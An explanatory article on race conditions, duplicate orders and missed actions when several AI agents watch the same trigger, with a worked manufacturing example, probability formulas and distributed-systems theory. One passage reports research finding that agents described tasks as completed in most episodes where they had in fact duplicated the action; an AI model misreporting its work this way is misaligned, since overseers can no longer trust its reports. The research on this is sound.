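# Race conditions and duplicate execution when several AI agents watch for the same condition

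## Several agents watching for one condition

When a person or organisation gives several AI agents the same conditional instruction, "if X happens, do Y", more than one agent may find that X has happened. Y may then happen twice, or in two incompatible versions, or not at all because each agent left it to another. Engineers have called such faults race conditions since at least 1954. AI agents bring back a slower version of the problem, because minutes can pass between an agent reading the state of the world and acting on it.

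An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. Some of the text the model produces takes the form of tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "read the stock of part P" or "send this order", that ordinary software carries out. The software then adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from, where the result stays exactly as it arrived. If the stock table showed 12 at nine o'clock, the context still contains 12 at ten, even if the stock has changed, and only another tool call will correct it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added last-modified timestamps to the memory files of its coding agent, Claude Code, to help the model tell fresh notes from stale ones. A timestamp shows how old a reading is, but not whether it is still correct.

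The principal is the person or organisation the agents act for. The trigger is the condition in the instruction, and a watcher is an agent that checks for it. An occurrence is one instance of the condition coming true, and it should lead to one response.

### How an agent watches

Polling means checking a condition repeatedly at intervals. Anthropic's Claude Code has a command that re-runs a prompt at a fixed interval or lets the model choose a delay of one minute to one hour, based on what it found last time. Each check can start later than scheduled. The prompt waits until the session finishes its current turn, and the software deliberately delays most recurring runs by up to half the interval or 30 minutes, whichever is shorter, so that many sessions do not call the model at the same instant.

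With push, an outside system sends a message when something changes. The message may go to a session that is already open, as with Anthropic's channels feature, or it may start a new one. Push is usually faster than polling, but a notification can fail to arrive. For example, a channel delivers events only while its session is open, and the cloud version of Anthropic's scheduled tasks drops GitHub events above an hourly cap.

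An agent can also notice a condition by chance, for example when it reads a table for another purpose and the contents match a standing instruction in its context. Conventional software rarely does this, because a program checks a condition only where a programmer wrote the check. An agent may act on a standing instruction during any task, which makes it hard for a principal to list which agents are watching for which conditions.

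### Three agents and part P

Suppose a small manufacturer has three agents. The purchasing agent polls the stock ledger every half hour. The warehouse agent receives a notification whenever someone books parts in or out. The assistant answers staff questions and checks the ledger only when a question requires it. All three have the same instruction: "if stock of part P falls below 10 and no order is open, order 100". A worker then takes four units of P, and the stock falls from 12 to 8.

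The warehouse agent gets its notification, reads a stock of 8, finds no open order and starts preparing one, which includes looking up the supplier's terms. Before it sends the order, the purchasing agent runs its half-hourly check and also finds a stock of 8 and no open order. Both agents send orders, and 200 parts arrive. This is double execution, in which one occurrence triggers the same response more than once. Whether it happens depends on the time between the two checks and how long each agent takes to place an order.

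Agents can also produce conflicting responses, which are different responses to one occurrence whose combined effect no single agent would have chosen. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 100 of P from the regular supplier, while the warehouse agent, having read that this supplier is three weeks behind, orders 100 of a compatible part and has the machines adjusted to fit it. Either action would have been enough on its own, but together they leave the manufacturer with a full shelf of P and machines set up for a different part. Conflicting responses are harder to spot than plain duplicates because a search for two identical orders will not find them.

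Agents can also have inconsistent views of whether anything has happened. The assistant opened the ledger at nine, when it showed 12, and at ten it tells a foreman that P needs no order. This is a stale view, a belief that was true when the agent read the ledger but has since become false. A stale view can also cause a duplicate order. An agent that read "no open order" a minute before a colleague's order went through still has that line in its context and will order again because of it.

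Missed execution occurs when no agent responds to the condition, although at least one could have. The warehouse agent sees the 8 but does nothing, since ordering is normally the purchasing agent's job. The purchasing agent finds a note from the assistant that the warehouse has noticed the shortage, and assumes it is being handled. Both inferences are reasonable. A week later the part runs out, and none of the three logs contains an error.

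In a race condition, the outcome depends on the relative timing of actions that nobody controls. For example, suppose two programs each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. If both read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and the counter ends at 1. If one had finished before the other began, the counter would have ended at 2. The usual fix is an atomic operation, a step that no other agent or program can interrupt or observe half done. Many databases offer "add 1 to this number" and "insert this record unless it exists already" as atomic operations. If two callers try the same insert at the same moment, exactly one succeeds.

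At the manufacturer, reading the ledger and sending the order are separate tool calls, with model reasoning in between. The check-then-act gap is the time between an agent reading the state and its action becoming visible to the other agents. This gap is a tiny fraction of a second in the counter program, but seconds or minutes for an agent. Everything the other agents read during that time is out of date, and they can't tell. Missed execution fits the definition less well, since agents that rely on one another can leave a job undone regardless of timing.

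### How this differs from a retry

Software engineers mostly know duplicate actions from a different cause, a single agent or program handling the same request twice. Leo9 (2026), in *Copilot Studio bot in Teams occasionally sends duplicate responses*, reported that a bot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, sometimes answered one message twice. A Microsoft employee replied that Teams resends a message if the bot has not acknowledged it within about 10 to 15 seconds. Both runs then have the same activity identifier, which lets an administrator recognise the fault. A receiver can also use such an identifier to discard the repeat. Some duplicates come from bugs. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, a reply in the thread *Scheduled automation ran twice* confirmed that a time-zone error was starting each automation an hour early and then again at the right time.

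When two agents each order 100 of P, they have made two separate decisions, and each has acted once, correctly, on what it had read. The orders have different identifiers and probably different wording, so the supplier has no reason to treat the later one as a copy. Nylas, which sells email interfaces to software developers, draws the same distinction in its guide to preventing duplicate replies. It lists redelivered notifications and parallel copies of one agent's program as causes, and gives a technical guard for each. Nylas considers a mailbox watched by two different agents a harder case, because "the conflict isn't a duplicate event, it's a coordination problem".

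### Where agents share a trigger in 2026

A shared mailbox is probably the simplest case. Two agents, or an agent and a person, see the same message come in and both decide to answer. Nylas advises customers to avoid this by giving each agent its own address, so that each message has a single owner.

Some products deliberately let one chat message trigger several agents. OpenClaw's manual page *Broadcast groups* describes an experimental feature that runs up to 16 agents on one incoming message in WhatsApp, Slack and similar services. In the newer form of the feature, a message starts only the agents it mentions, or all of them if it mentions none. By default they run in parallel for a single round, each in its own session, so no agent sees another's answer before giving its own. That suits the uses OpenClaw suggests, such as checking the same code for style and security. But the agents may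 also have tools that write files and execute commands. If the manufacturer's three agents were in such a channel, the message "we're nearly out of P" would reach all three, and each of them can place orders.

Other makers have tried to keep agents quiet, mainly for the sake of the people in the conversation. Gumloop's *How Do I Run Multiple Agents in the Same Slack Channel?* explains that once three or more people have joined a thread, an agent allowed to answer any message there answers only when mentioned. Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026) recommends that an agent add an "eyes" emoji to a request when it starts work and replace it with a tick when it finishes. A second agent could look for the emoji before starting, but looking and adding are separate steps, so if both agents look before either adds the emoji, both will start work.

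Scheduled and event-driven agents share triggers less deliberately. An Anthropic cloud task is a saved prompt that starts at a set time, when another program calls it, or when an event occurs in a GitHub repository. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool starts the task when errors cross a threshold, and Claude investigates and drafts a pull request, a proposed code change that someone must approve. These tasks belong to individual accounts and teammates do not share them, so two engineers at one company could set up tasks for the same alert without knowing it. Each GitHub event also starts a new session, so two updates to one pull request produce two independent sessions. OpenAI's *Automations* covers recurring runs of its coding agent Codex, including one that keeps checking a pull request and fixes new review comments. Such a run does not depend on whether another company's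 agent is working on the same pull request.

Platforms' existing safeguards tend to work within one agent's runs. GitHub's *Concurrency Control* describes the rules for GitHub's agentic workflows, which are automated jobs with an AI agent inside. GitHub groups runs by workflow name and issue number, so two different workflows on the same issue fall into different groups. To save resources, it also allows only one agent job at a time per AI engine by default. Two workflows on the same engine therefore take turns, but the later one can still repeat the job.

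Duplicate actions could do the most harm in incident response, where agents may change running systems. Microsoft lets customers of its SRE Agent (for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running) write response plans, each of which sends incidents that match a filter to a chosen agent. New plans are autonomous by default, so the agent applies its remedy without asking. When a customer first connects a source of incidents, the system may automatically create a starter plan. Microsoft warns customers to look for this plan and delete it, because overlapping plans can cause incidents to be "processed twice". A cooldown, three hours by default, merges repeated firings of one alert rule into a single investigation, but it is available only for Azure Monitor alerts and is meant for noisy rules, not for two plans that match the same incident. PagerDuty, a service that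 alerts engineers on call, also offers an incident agent, *Paige (SRE Agent)*. Microsoft's agent accepts PagerDuty incidents, so a customer who uses both may have two agents investigating the same outage.

### Two recorded cases

Worktrunk is an open-source command-line tool whose maintainer has Claude agents handle some of the project's GitHub traffic. In March 2026, one workflow answered people who mentioned the project's bot, and another sorted new issues. A user commented on an existing issue and filed a new one within seconds, both about the same fault. *fix(review-pr): add overlapping PR detection to catch duplicate bot fixes* (worktrunk-bot, 2026) records that each workflow opened its own pull request, and that the two changed the same six files in nearly the same way. A reviewing agent then looked at the pull requests one at a time and criticised one for omitting changes that were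 in the other. Around the same time, two runs of the mention workflow commented on another pull request within 17 seconds of each other.

The maintainer suggested letting the sorting workflow handle every new issue. worktrunk-bot answered that this was worth doing but would not have prevented this duplicate, because the workflows had started from different events on different issues. The project still adopted the rule, and Worktrunk's *CI Automation Security Model* now includes it "to avoid two workflows racing" to fix one bug. To catch the remaining duplicates, worktrunk-bot proposed that the reviewer look for other open pull requests touching the same files. The race would remain, since removing it would require a lock across workflows. The harm was small because only the maintainer can merge changes into the project, so the duplicate only used some computing and led to a misleading review.

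Bob is an AI agent that runs in several parallel sessions and keeps a blog. *Three Bobs, One Bug Fix* (Bob, 2026) describes how three sessions took up the same issue on 8 May, after 12 identification numbers were each found twice in a list of ideas. Within 29 minutes of the issue being filed, all three had found the 12 pairs, written scripts to renumber them and added the same checking function, character for character. Each session ran for about ten minutes, and two of the three contributed nothing that lasted. Two sessions also made conflicting changes by giving the number 251 to different rows, which created a new duplicate. An automatic check caught it before it could persist.

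Neither account shows how often this happens, and both come from software projects, where duplicates are unusually easy to see and discard. Version control and review come between an agent's work and its effect, but a purchase order or an email to a customer often has no such stage. The sessions also ran copies of one agent, which makes near-identical work more likely than it would be among the manufacturer's three agents. Bob's diagnosis still applies to the manufacturer's agents. The sessions had done what they were supposed to do, but the system lacked a claim, which is a record, made in one atomic step before any work starts, that one agent has taken the job. The project had designed a claim but had not yet built it.

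## How one trigger produces two actions, or none

The timeline below puts clock times to the manufacturer's double order of part P. There is no claim for either agent to check.

| Time | Event | Open orders for P |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A worker takes four units of P, and the stock falls from 12 to 8 | 0 |
| 10:00:05 | The warehouse agent reads "stock 8, no open order" | 0 |
| 10:00:30 | The purchasing agent reads "stock 8, no open order" | 0 |
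| 10:00:50 | The warehouse agent's order for 100 goes through | 1 |
| 10:01:15 | The purchasing agent's order for 100 goes through | 2 |

Each agent took 45 seconds from reading the state to ordering. The purchasing agent's reading was correct for the first 20 seconds, until the other agent's order became visible at 10:00:50, and out of date for the remaining 25. Nothing in the purchasing agent's context showed the change. If it had read the state at 10:00:51, it would have found the open order and stopped. The duplicate therefore depends on whether the second agent reads the state before the first order becomes visible.

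*S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents that edit shared data, defines the fault in nearly the same way. Two agents read the same version of an item, and both write changes based on that version, without rereading the item between the two writes. An earlier draft defined the race as a final state outside every valid path to the goal. Reviewers called this circular because nobody had a workable test for which paths are valid. The current definition, based on timing, doesn't specify how much harm follows. In a shared document, the later write silently replaces the earlier one, while the quantities in two purchase orders are added together.

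### The chance of a duplicate

Suppose that n agents each check the condition every T seconds, at random moments independent of one another. An agent's action becomes visible to the others L seconds after it reads the state, so L is the length of the check-then-act gap. If L is at most T, the chance that one occurrence leads to at least one duplicate is

1 − (1 − L/T)^n

After the stock falls, each agent's next check is equally likely to come at any point in the following T seconds. If one agent checks u seconds after the fall, the other n − 1 agents all check more than L seconds after it with probability ((T − L − u)/T)^(n−1), and there is no duplicate. Any of the n agents can be the earliest, and u can lie anywhere from 0 to T − L, so integrating over u with density 1/T and multiplying by n gives (1 − L/T)^n for the chance of no duplicate. Similar reasoning gives the average number of orders,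 1 + nL/T − (L/T)^n.

With three agents that each check once a minute, the results are:

| Gap L | Chance of a duplicate | Average number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.25% | 1.0025 |
| 2 seconds | 9.7% | 1.10 |
| 30 seconds | 87.5% | 2.375 |
| 45 seconds | 98.4% | 2.83 |

A gap of a twentieth of a second is plausible for ordinary software, and a gap of 30 seconds is plausible for an agent. Checking less often makes duplicates less likely but delays detection. With a 30-second gap, the manufacturer would have to lengthen the interval between checks from one minute to ten hours to bring the chance of duplication back down to 0.25%. The stock would then be below 10 for two and a half hours, on average, before any agent checked it.

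The formula assumes that all agents have the same interval and the same fixed gap, that none crashes, and that each one orders if and only if it reads low stock and no open order. Language models behave less uniformly. If one of the three misreads the ledger and does nothing, duplicates become less likely, but the agents also give less protection against a missed order.

The assumption that the agents check at independent times is probably the weakest, because people tend to schedule checks at round times. If all three agents check on the hour, they read the same state and the manufacturer gets 300 parts. The random delay that Claude Code adds to recurring runs makes this less likely. Deliberate spacing can work better or worse than random timing, depending on the gap. Three agents that check exactly 20 seconds apart never produce a duplicate if the gap is shorter than 20 seconds, but they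 place two orders every time if the gap is 30 seconds.

A notification pushed to all agents at once makes duplication nearly certain, because the agents start within moments of each other and all read the state before any of them has acted. At the manufacturer, the warehouse agent reacts to a notification but the purchasing agent checks every half hour, so the chance of duplication is L/T, or 2.5% with a 45-second gap.

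### Why the gap is long for agents

Database designers have dealt with this gap between reading and writing for decades, but mostly under easier conditions. A database transaction, a group of steps that takes effect as a whole or not at all, works from locked data or a fixed snapshot, and theory assumes that the lock or snapshot is needed only for a limited time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) contrasts this with an agent, which spends "seconds to minutes" on inference between reading and writing. During that time, nothing locks the data the agent has read, and checking it again takes considerable work. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on multi-agent coordination, treats the resulting outdated views of the data as its central problem.

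Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests realistic values for L. In interactive Claude Code sessions, the median turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months before. A turn is only a rough stand-in for L, since an agent may read the decisive fact late in its turn, and most of these sessions involved programming, not stock control. If L were 45 seconds, three agents that each check every half hour would duplicate about 7% of orders. If L were 45 minutes, every other agent would check at least once before the order became visible, so duplicates would be certain.

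Human approval adds to the gap. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, a sensible precaution. But if an agent reads the ledger at 5 p.m. and a manager approves its order at 9 a.m. the next day, L is 16 hours. The manager sees a reasonable order for 100 parts and may not know that someone else approved one the evening before.

The gap also continues after the agent acts, until the other agents can see the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, list lagging copies of a database among the reasons why an action that fits the visible state can still create a duplicate. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built such delays into a test environment of six simulated services that follow the conventions of real ones. The sent-mail folder and the ticket search run 120 seconds behind, one social network's list of posts runs 180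 seconds behind, and another network has no list. Even an agent that decided instantly would have a two-minute gap with the mail service, and on the network without a list the gap would never close.

A gap that is normally short can also grow without warning. A major outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began this way in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three independent copies of a program called the DNS Enactor, which all watched for new plans that set the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database service. Each copy checked once that a plan was newer than the last one applied, then applied it to each endpoint in turn. Endpoints are the named addresses that customers connect to.

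On 19 October one copy ran into unusual delays. While it was still going through its list, another copy applied a much newer plan to every endpoint and started deleting old plans. The delayed copy then wrote its old plan over the new one at the main regional endpoint, because its check had passed long before. The clean-up deleted this old plan, which left the endpoint with no addresses. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB in the region for almost three hours, and further faults lasted until the next afternoon. Each update to an endpoint was a proper transaction, but the check was not part of it. A long gap between the check and the write was unusual for these conventional programs, which usually finished quickly, but it is normal for a language model.

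Security researchers call this kind of fault time-of-check to time-of-use, and they worry mainly about an attacker who changes a file after a program has approved it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this fault in language-model agents, and it used 66 realistic tasks. Lilienthal and Hong tried rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and combining the tools that check and act into one. With all three together, the share of executed runs that contained such a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Combining the tools is the most thorough fix in principle, because the model no longer reasons between the check and the action, but a developer has to know in advance which check belongs to which action.

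### Why "exactly once" is hard to promise

A principal might want each trigger to produce its action exactly once. A claim helps, since only one agent can take the occurrence, but it doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the warehouse agent records its claim, sends the order, and stops before recording that the order went out, perhaps because its process died or somebody closed the session. The purchasing agent then finds a claim with no result and has to decide whether to order.

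It cannot decide correctly in every case, for reasons that rest on three premises:

1. Acting and recording the action are separate steps. The order goes into the supplier's system and the record into the manufacturer's, so one happens before the other.
2. An agent can stop between any two steps.
3. The agent that takes over knows only what the records show.

The records look the same whether the warehouse agent stopped just before or just after sending the order, so any fixed rule makes the purchasing agent do the same thing in both cases. If the rule is to order, the manufacturer gets 200 parts whenever the warehouse agent had already sent its order. If the rule is not to order, nobody orders the parts when the warehouse agent stopped before sending. A more capable model doesn't help, because its input doesn't show whether the order was sent.

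Engineers therefore usually choose between two weaker guarantees. At-most-once means that an occurrence leads to one action or none, and at-least-once means that it leads to one or more. The order of two lines of code can determine which guarantee a system provides. The documentation of Apache Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, gives the example of a program that works through a list of messages and saves its position so that another can take over. If the program saves its position before processing a message and crashes in between, its successor skips that message. If it processes the message first and crashes before saving, its successor processes it again. At the manufacturer, recording before ordering risks an empty shelf, and ordering before recording risks a double delivery.

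A missed order of this kind can last a long time. Polling normally gives an agent that overlooked the low stock another chance, because the stock is still 8 at the next check. But once an order is recorded as open, the trigger is off for every later check, and nothing turns it back on if the order was never sent. Agents can also fail to act without a crash, when each relies on another to do it.

The argument fails if acting and recording are both writes to the same database, because one transaction can include both, and a crash then leaves either both writes or neither. Kafka's documentation recommends this approach, advising programs to save their position in the same place as their output. It also warns that many claims of "exactly-once" delivery are misleading because they leave out certain failures. The manufacturer could use this method for its internal records, but it cannot include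 the supplier's order system in its own transaction. The argument also fails if the receiver recognises and ignores repeats, since the purchasing agent can then safely send the order again.

Asking the supplier whether an order has arrived often works, but it fails if the order can still be on its way. Li proves this for an action that is not safe to repeat. Any policy that always gets the order placed within an hour when the original request is lost must send the order again within that hour. If the original request is only delayed and arrives after two hours, the agent has the same information during the first hour as it would if the request had been lost, so it sends the order again and the supplier receives both. If the supplier guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long before checking, but few services publish one.

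Li's experiments show the same divide. They ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes, in which the software injected faults into single agents' requests. When only the acknowledgement was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, but they duplicated it in 56% when the request was still in flight. These were retries by one agent, but an agent that takes over from another faces the same uncertainty and usually has less context. Agents' own reports are little help in finding duplicates afterwards, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

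### How much each guarantee is worth

*At-Most-Once Semantics in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (Kentros, Kiayias and colleagues, 2009) considers a group of processes (running programs) that share a memory and have n jobs to do, none of which may happen twice. If f of the processes crash at the worst possible moments, no method can guarantee that more than n − f jobs get done. The paper calls this a lower bound, although it is an upper limit on the number of jobs that can be guaranteed. For two processes, the paper gives methods that reach this limit.

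The reason is essentially the crash argument, applied f times. Each crashing process can stop at a point where the others can't tell whether it has done its current job. They must then never attempt that job, so each crash can leave one job undone. With 40 parts running low at once and two agents that may crash, the manufacturer can be sure of 38 orders at best. With one part and one crash, n − f is zero, so an at-most-once rule cannot guarantee any action on a single trigger if even one agent may fail.

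"Asynchronous" in the paper's title means that there is no limit on how slow a process may be, so other processes cannot tell a crashed process from a slow one. This describes language-model agents fairly well, since an agent that has been silent for ten minutes may have crashed or may still be reading the supplier's terms.

The opposite problem is called Do-All. Georgiou et al. (2005) define it as solved when every task is done and at least one working processor knows this. *Performing Work Efficiently in the Presence of Faults*, by Dwork, Halpern and Waarts, introduced the problem and showed that the work always gets done if at least one process survives. The paper covers only work that is harmless to repeat. If a process does a job but fails before reporting it, its successor has "no choice but to repeat" the job. The main example is checking that the valves in a nuclear reactor are closed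 before anyone adds fuel. Repeating that check is harmless, unlike adding the fuel twice.

The simplest solution is for every process to do every job. This needs no messages, but t processes with n jobs carry out t × n jobs in total. If instead one process works at a time and reports after each job, the total is never more than n + t − 1, because each crash causes at most one job to be repeated and at least one process survives. No method can do better in the worst case. With one order and three agents, the maximum is three orders. This happens if the warehouse agent and then the purchasing agent each place the order and crash before reporting it, and the assistant orders again. One trigger and three unreliable agents may therefore produce three orders under at-least-once execution, or none under at-most-once execution.

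Dwork and colleagues also decided in advance who takes over from whom. Each process has a rank, and before taking over it waits long enough for all those ahead of it to have finished or crashed. This works because their model is synchronous, meaning every step has a known maximum duration, so a message that fails to arrive on time proves a crash. On real networks a late message doesn't prove that, but monitoring software uses ranks in much the same way.

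### Watchers that overlap on purpose

Prometheus is open-source monitoring software that tests rules such as "alert someone if this server stops responding". Volz (2023) explains in *High Availability for Prometheus and Alertmanager* that operators commonly run two or three identical Prometheus servers that all test the same rules, so that an alert gets through even if one server is down. Each server sends its alerts to every copy of a companion program, Alertmanager, which notifies people. Operators therefore deliberately create the manufacturer's situation, in which several watchers check for the same condition but only one response is intended.

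Prometheus' *High Availability* sets out how the copies of Alertmanager avoid notifying people several times. They rank themselves alphabetically by name, and each waits 15 seconds for every copy ahead of it. It then looks in a log of sent notices, which the copies keep in step by passing updates to one another several times a second. If the log has no matching notice, the copy sends one and adds an entry. With three copies:

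- In normal running, AM-1 sends the notice immediately. AM-2 looks after 15 seconds and AM-3 after 30 seconds, and both find the entry and do nothing.
- If AM-1 is down, the others notice through checks that run every second, and move up in rank. AM-2 now sends the notice immediately, and AM-3 finds its entry.
- If the network splits and cuts AM-1 off from the other two, AM-1 still sends its notice. AM-2 cannot see AM-1, so it ranks itself first and sends one as well. AM-3 finds AM-2's entry, and people receive two notices.

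The last result is deliberate, because the developers would rather send a notice twice than miss an alert. They call this "fail open". No copy needs the agreement of a majority before it acts, so a single surviving copy can send the notice. But a larger group can split into more pieces, and if none of the copies can reach another, people get as many notices as there are copies. Each copy also sends the notice before it writes to the log, which gives at-least-once delivery but leads to a repeat if the copy crashes between the two steps.

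The 15-second wait is long enough only because sending a notice is quick. Grafana's *Configure high availability*, the manual for a monitoring product that includes Alertmanager, says that the wait may need to be longer when servers are far apart or the network is slow. The wait must be longer than L. Suppose the manufacturer's three agents looked at 0, 15 and 30 seconds, and each agent's order became visible 45 seconds after it looked. The first order would become visible at 45 seconds, so all three agents would order. A wait of 45 minutes would cover nearly all the turns that Anthropic measured, but if the first two agents had failed and nobody noticed, the third would not start for an hour and a half.

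Agents could instead take turns recording a claim before they start reasoning. Writing a claim takes a fraction of a second, so short waits would again be enough. But an agent that claims the job and then crashes will block the others unless the claim expires by itself, as a lease does.

Grafana can also reduce the overlap with single-node evaluation mode, which is still in public preview. By default, every Grafana server tests every rule, which multiplies the load on the data sources by the number of servers. In single-node mode, the group chooses one server to test all the rules and pass any alerts to the others so that they can take over. If that server fails, another replaces it after a short gap in which no rules are tested, so a condition could be missed.

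For language-model agents the saving would be larger, since every check requires a model call. The break might also be longer, because an agent's failure is harder to establish than a server's. Although the mode removes duplicate checks, a network split can still lead to two notices, because each server has its own Alertmanager and the Alertmanagers divide up the sending as described above.

### Which mistake costs more

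An agent that finds an unfinished claim has to weigh the risk of repeating the action against the risk of leaving it undone. Let p be the probability that the action has already happened, D the harm from doing it twice, and M the harm from not doing it at all. The expected harm is pD if the agent acts and (1 − p)M if it doesn't, so the agent should act if p is less than M/(M + D).

For an alert, M is usually far larger than D, because a second message is a nuisance but a missed one may leave a fault running all night. If missing the alert is 100 times as bad as repeating it, the agent should send it unless it is more than 99% sure that someone already has. A missed alert also looks the same as a night with no faults, so nobody is likely to correct it. Repeats still do harm as they build up, since people who get too many messages stop reading them.

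With payments, paying twice is usually worse than paying late. If it is ten times as bad, the agent should pay again only when the chance that the earlier payment went through is below about 9%. An unpaid supplier will send a reminder, but one paid twice may not mention it. A refund doesn't fully undo the error, and Li's grading still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

For part P, 100 surplus units tie up some cash and shelf space, while running out could stop production. The purchasing agent should probably lean towards ordering again, particularly if the supplier accepts returns. That advice would change if P were expensive or spoiled quickly, so the principal should state a preference in the instruction instead of leaving each agent to guess.

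With medicine, a repeated dose and a missed dose can both be serious, and which is worse depends on the drug. A second dose of insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and a missed dose of an epilepsy drug can bring on a seizure. When M and D are both high, neither default is safe, so the agent should stop and ask someone to look at the patient or count the remaining tablets, because those show what happened even when the records do not.

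## Agents that see different states

In the failures so far, the manufacturer's agents mostly agreed that part P was short. But agents that are honest and read correctly can also disagree about whether the trigger's condition was ever met. One agent may have a stale view, which was true when it read the ledger. Another may have a partial view, because it can reach only some of the relevant sources. And sometimes two agents have read every record, but the records don't show which of two events happened first. (Agents may also interpret vague wording differently, which is a separate problem.)

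Agents can correct a stale view by reading the state again, but they need wider access to correct a partial one. Neither remedy helps if nobody recorded the order of events.

### Stale views

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) counts a reading as stale only while it differs from what the agent would get by reading the same source now. An agent can therefore miss a change without holding a stale reading. Suppose the stock falls from 12 to 8 and somebody then returns four units. The assistant's nine o'clock reading of 12 matches the ledger again, so it is no longer stale, but the assistant has missed the period when the stock was below 10. The warehouse agent did not miss it, because it got a notification for each booking. If asked whether P ran low that morning, the two agents will give different answers.

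In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models check again when information they looked up earlier may be out of date, as a person probably would. They built conversations in 76 settings, from published regulations to stock markets, in which the model could answer the last question from an earlier tool result or call the tool again. They varied the time that passed before this question and asked people which choice they would prefer. Without timestamps, the models did about as well as random guessing, which scores 50% on the paper's measure. With timestamps, none scored above 65%.

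A year later, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) found that agents reliably checked the clock when the prompt left out the date, but often still described past appointments as upcoming. Besides knowing the time, an agent must work out which of its earlier readings may no longer be true.

Storing newer information doesn't always solve this. *STALE* (2026) examines a case in which a user of LightMem, a memory system for agents, had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem recognised the move, but when a question assumed that the user still lived in Seattle, its answer began with Seattle-specific advice. The system had kept both the old and new records, with no reliable step for deciding which applied.

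### Partial views

Suppose the manufacturer keeps P in two storerooms, with six units in one and seven in the other. If one agent can read only the first storeroom's ledger and another can read only the second's, each finds fewer than 10 units. A third agent that can read both ledgers finds 13 units and no shortage. All three readings are correct and current, so rereading the ledgers would not resolve the disagreement.

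The same can happen with orders. If a manager orders 100 units by phone and the supplier confirms by email, the assistant may find the confirmation in the mailbox while the purchasing agent finds no open order in the order system.

Even if agents tell each other what they see, they may still fail to combine it. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 kinds of problem, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents that could communicate freely. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open-weight models from 2025, had an average success rate of 37%. It reached only 62% on the simplest problems, where one agent can collect everyone's partial results. With GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate was 15–49% lower, in relative terms, when the data was split between two agents than when one agent had all of it.

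*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Silo-Bench*, attributes 37% of these failures to agents that submitted an answer too early. At the manufacturer, this would mean ordering before the other storeroom's figure arrives. Another 30% were failures to reach agreement.

The exact rates probably don't apply to the manufacturer. Today's models are much stronger, and adding two stock figures is easier than sorting a list across 50 agents. But the agents in the experiment knew that others held the rest of the data, while an agent at the manufacturer may not know that there is a second storeroom and so have no reason to ask.

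### When the order of events is unknown

Suppose the stock ledger and the order system are separate and exchange no messages. In the ledger, P goes from 12 to 8 when a worker takes four units, then to 30 when another worker returns 22 left over from a job. Around the same time, a clerk cancels an old order for P, so the order system goes from one open order to none. Each system lists its own changes in the right order, but neither shows how they relate to the other's. There are six joint states:

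| | Stock 12 | Stock 8 | Stock 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order open** | Start | Condition false | Condition false |
| **No open order** | Condition false | **Condition true** | End |

Any possible history runs from the top left to the bottom right, moving one cell right when the stock changes and one cell down when the clerk cancels the order. There are three such routes:

- If the clerk cancels while the stock is 12, the route passes through "stock 8, no open order", and the condition is met.
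- If the clerk cancels while the stock is 8, the route also passes through that cell.
- If the clerk cancels after the stock has reached 30, the route misses the cell, and the condition is never met.

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) introduced two terms for this situation. A condition *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one history that fits the records, and *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every such history. At the manufacturer, "below 10 and no open order" possibly but not definitely held.

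Two agents can disagree about whether the condition was met, even though both accounts fit every record. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a stock of 8, then finds no open order, and concludes that the condition was met. The warehouse agent finds an open order, then reads a stock of 30, and concludes that it wasn't. The records don't show which sequence of events took place, although a perfectly accurate common clock would.

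Each agent read the two systems at different moments, so the purchasing agent may have combined a stock level and an order status that never existed together. The sequence of the readings also matters. If the purchasing agent had first found no open order and then read a stock of 8, those readings would have shown that the condition was met, since the order was already closed when the stock was still 8. Likewise, if it had first read a stock of 30 and then found an open order, those readings would have shown that the condition was never met.

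#### How a message settles the question

A message between the systems also rules out some histories, because a message is always sent before it arrives. Suppose the ledger notifies the order system when the stock reaches 30, and the clerk cancels the order in response. "No open order" then can't occur with a stock of 12 or 8. That leaves only the third route, in which the condition never held. If instead the worker takes the four units only after hearing of the cancellation, "order open" can't occur with a stock of 8 or 30, so the condition definitely held.

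Cooper and Marzullo's method applies this reasoning automatically. Each process reports its changes to a monitor and attaches a vector timestamp, a list with one number for each process. The number for a process is the latest of its events that the sender knows of. Let e_i be the latest event of process i in some joint state, and V(e_i) its timestamp. The joint state is possible only if, for every pair of processes i and j,

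V(e_i)[i] ≥ V(e_j)[i]

Process j's state can't reflect an event at process i that hasn't happened yet. If we number the ledger's states 1, 2 and 3, a cancellation caused by the notice has a 3 in the ledger's position. A stock of 8 is state 2, so combining it with the cancellation fails the test.

To find out whether a condition definitely held, the monitor works through the possible joint states one step at a time and discards every state in which the condition is true. If no states remain, every possible history met the condition. In the original example, the monitor discards "stock 8, no open order" after two steps, but "stock 30, order open" remains, so the condition did not definitely hold. With n processes that each go through up to k events, there can be about k^n joint states to check, or a million for three processes with 100 events each.

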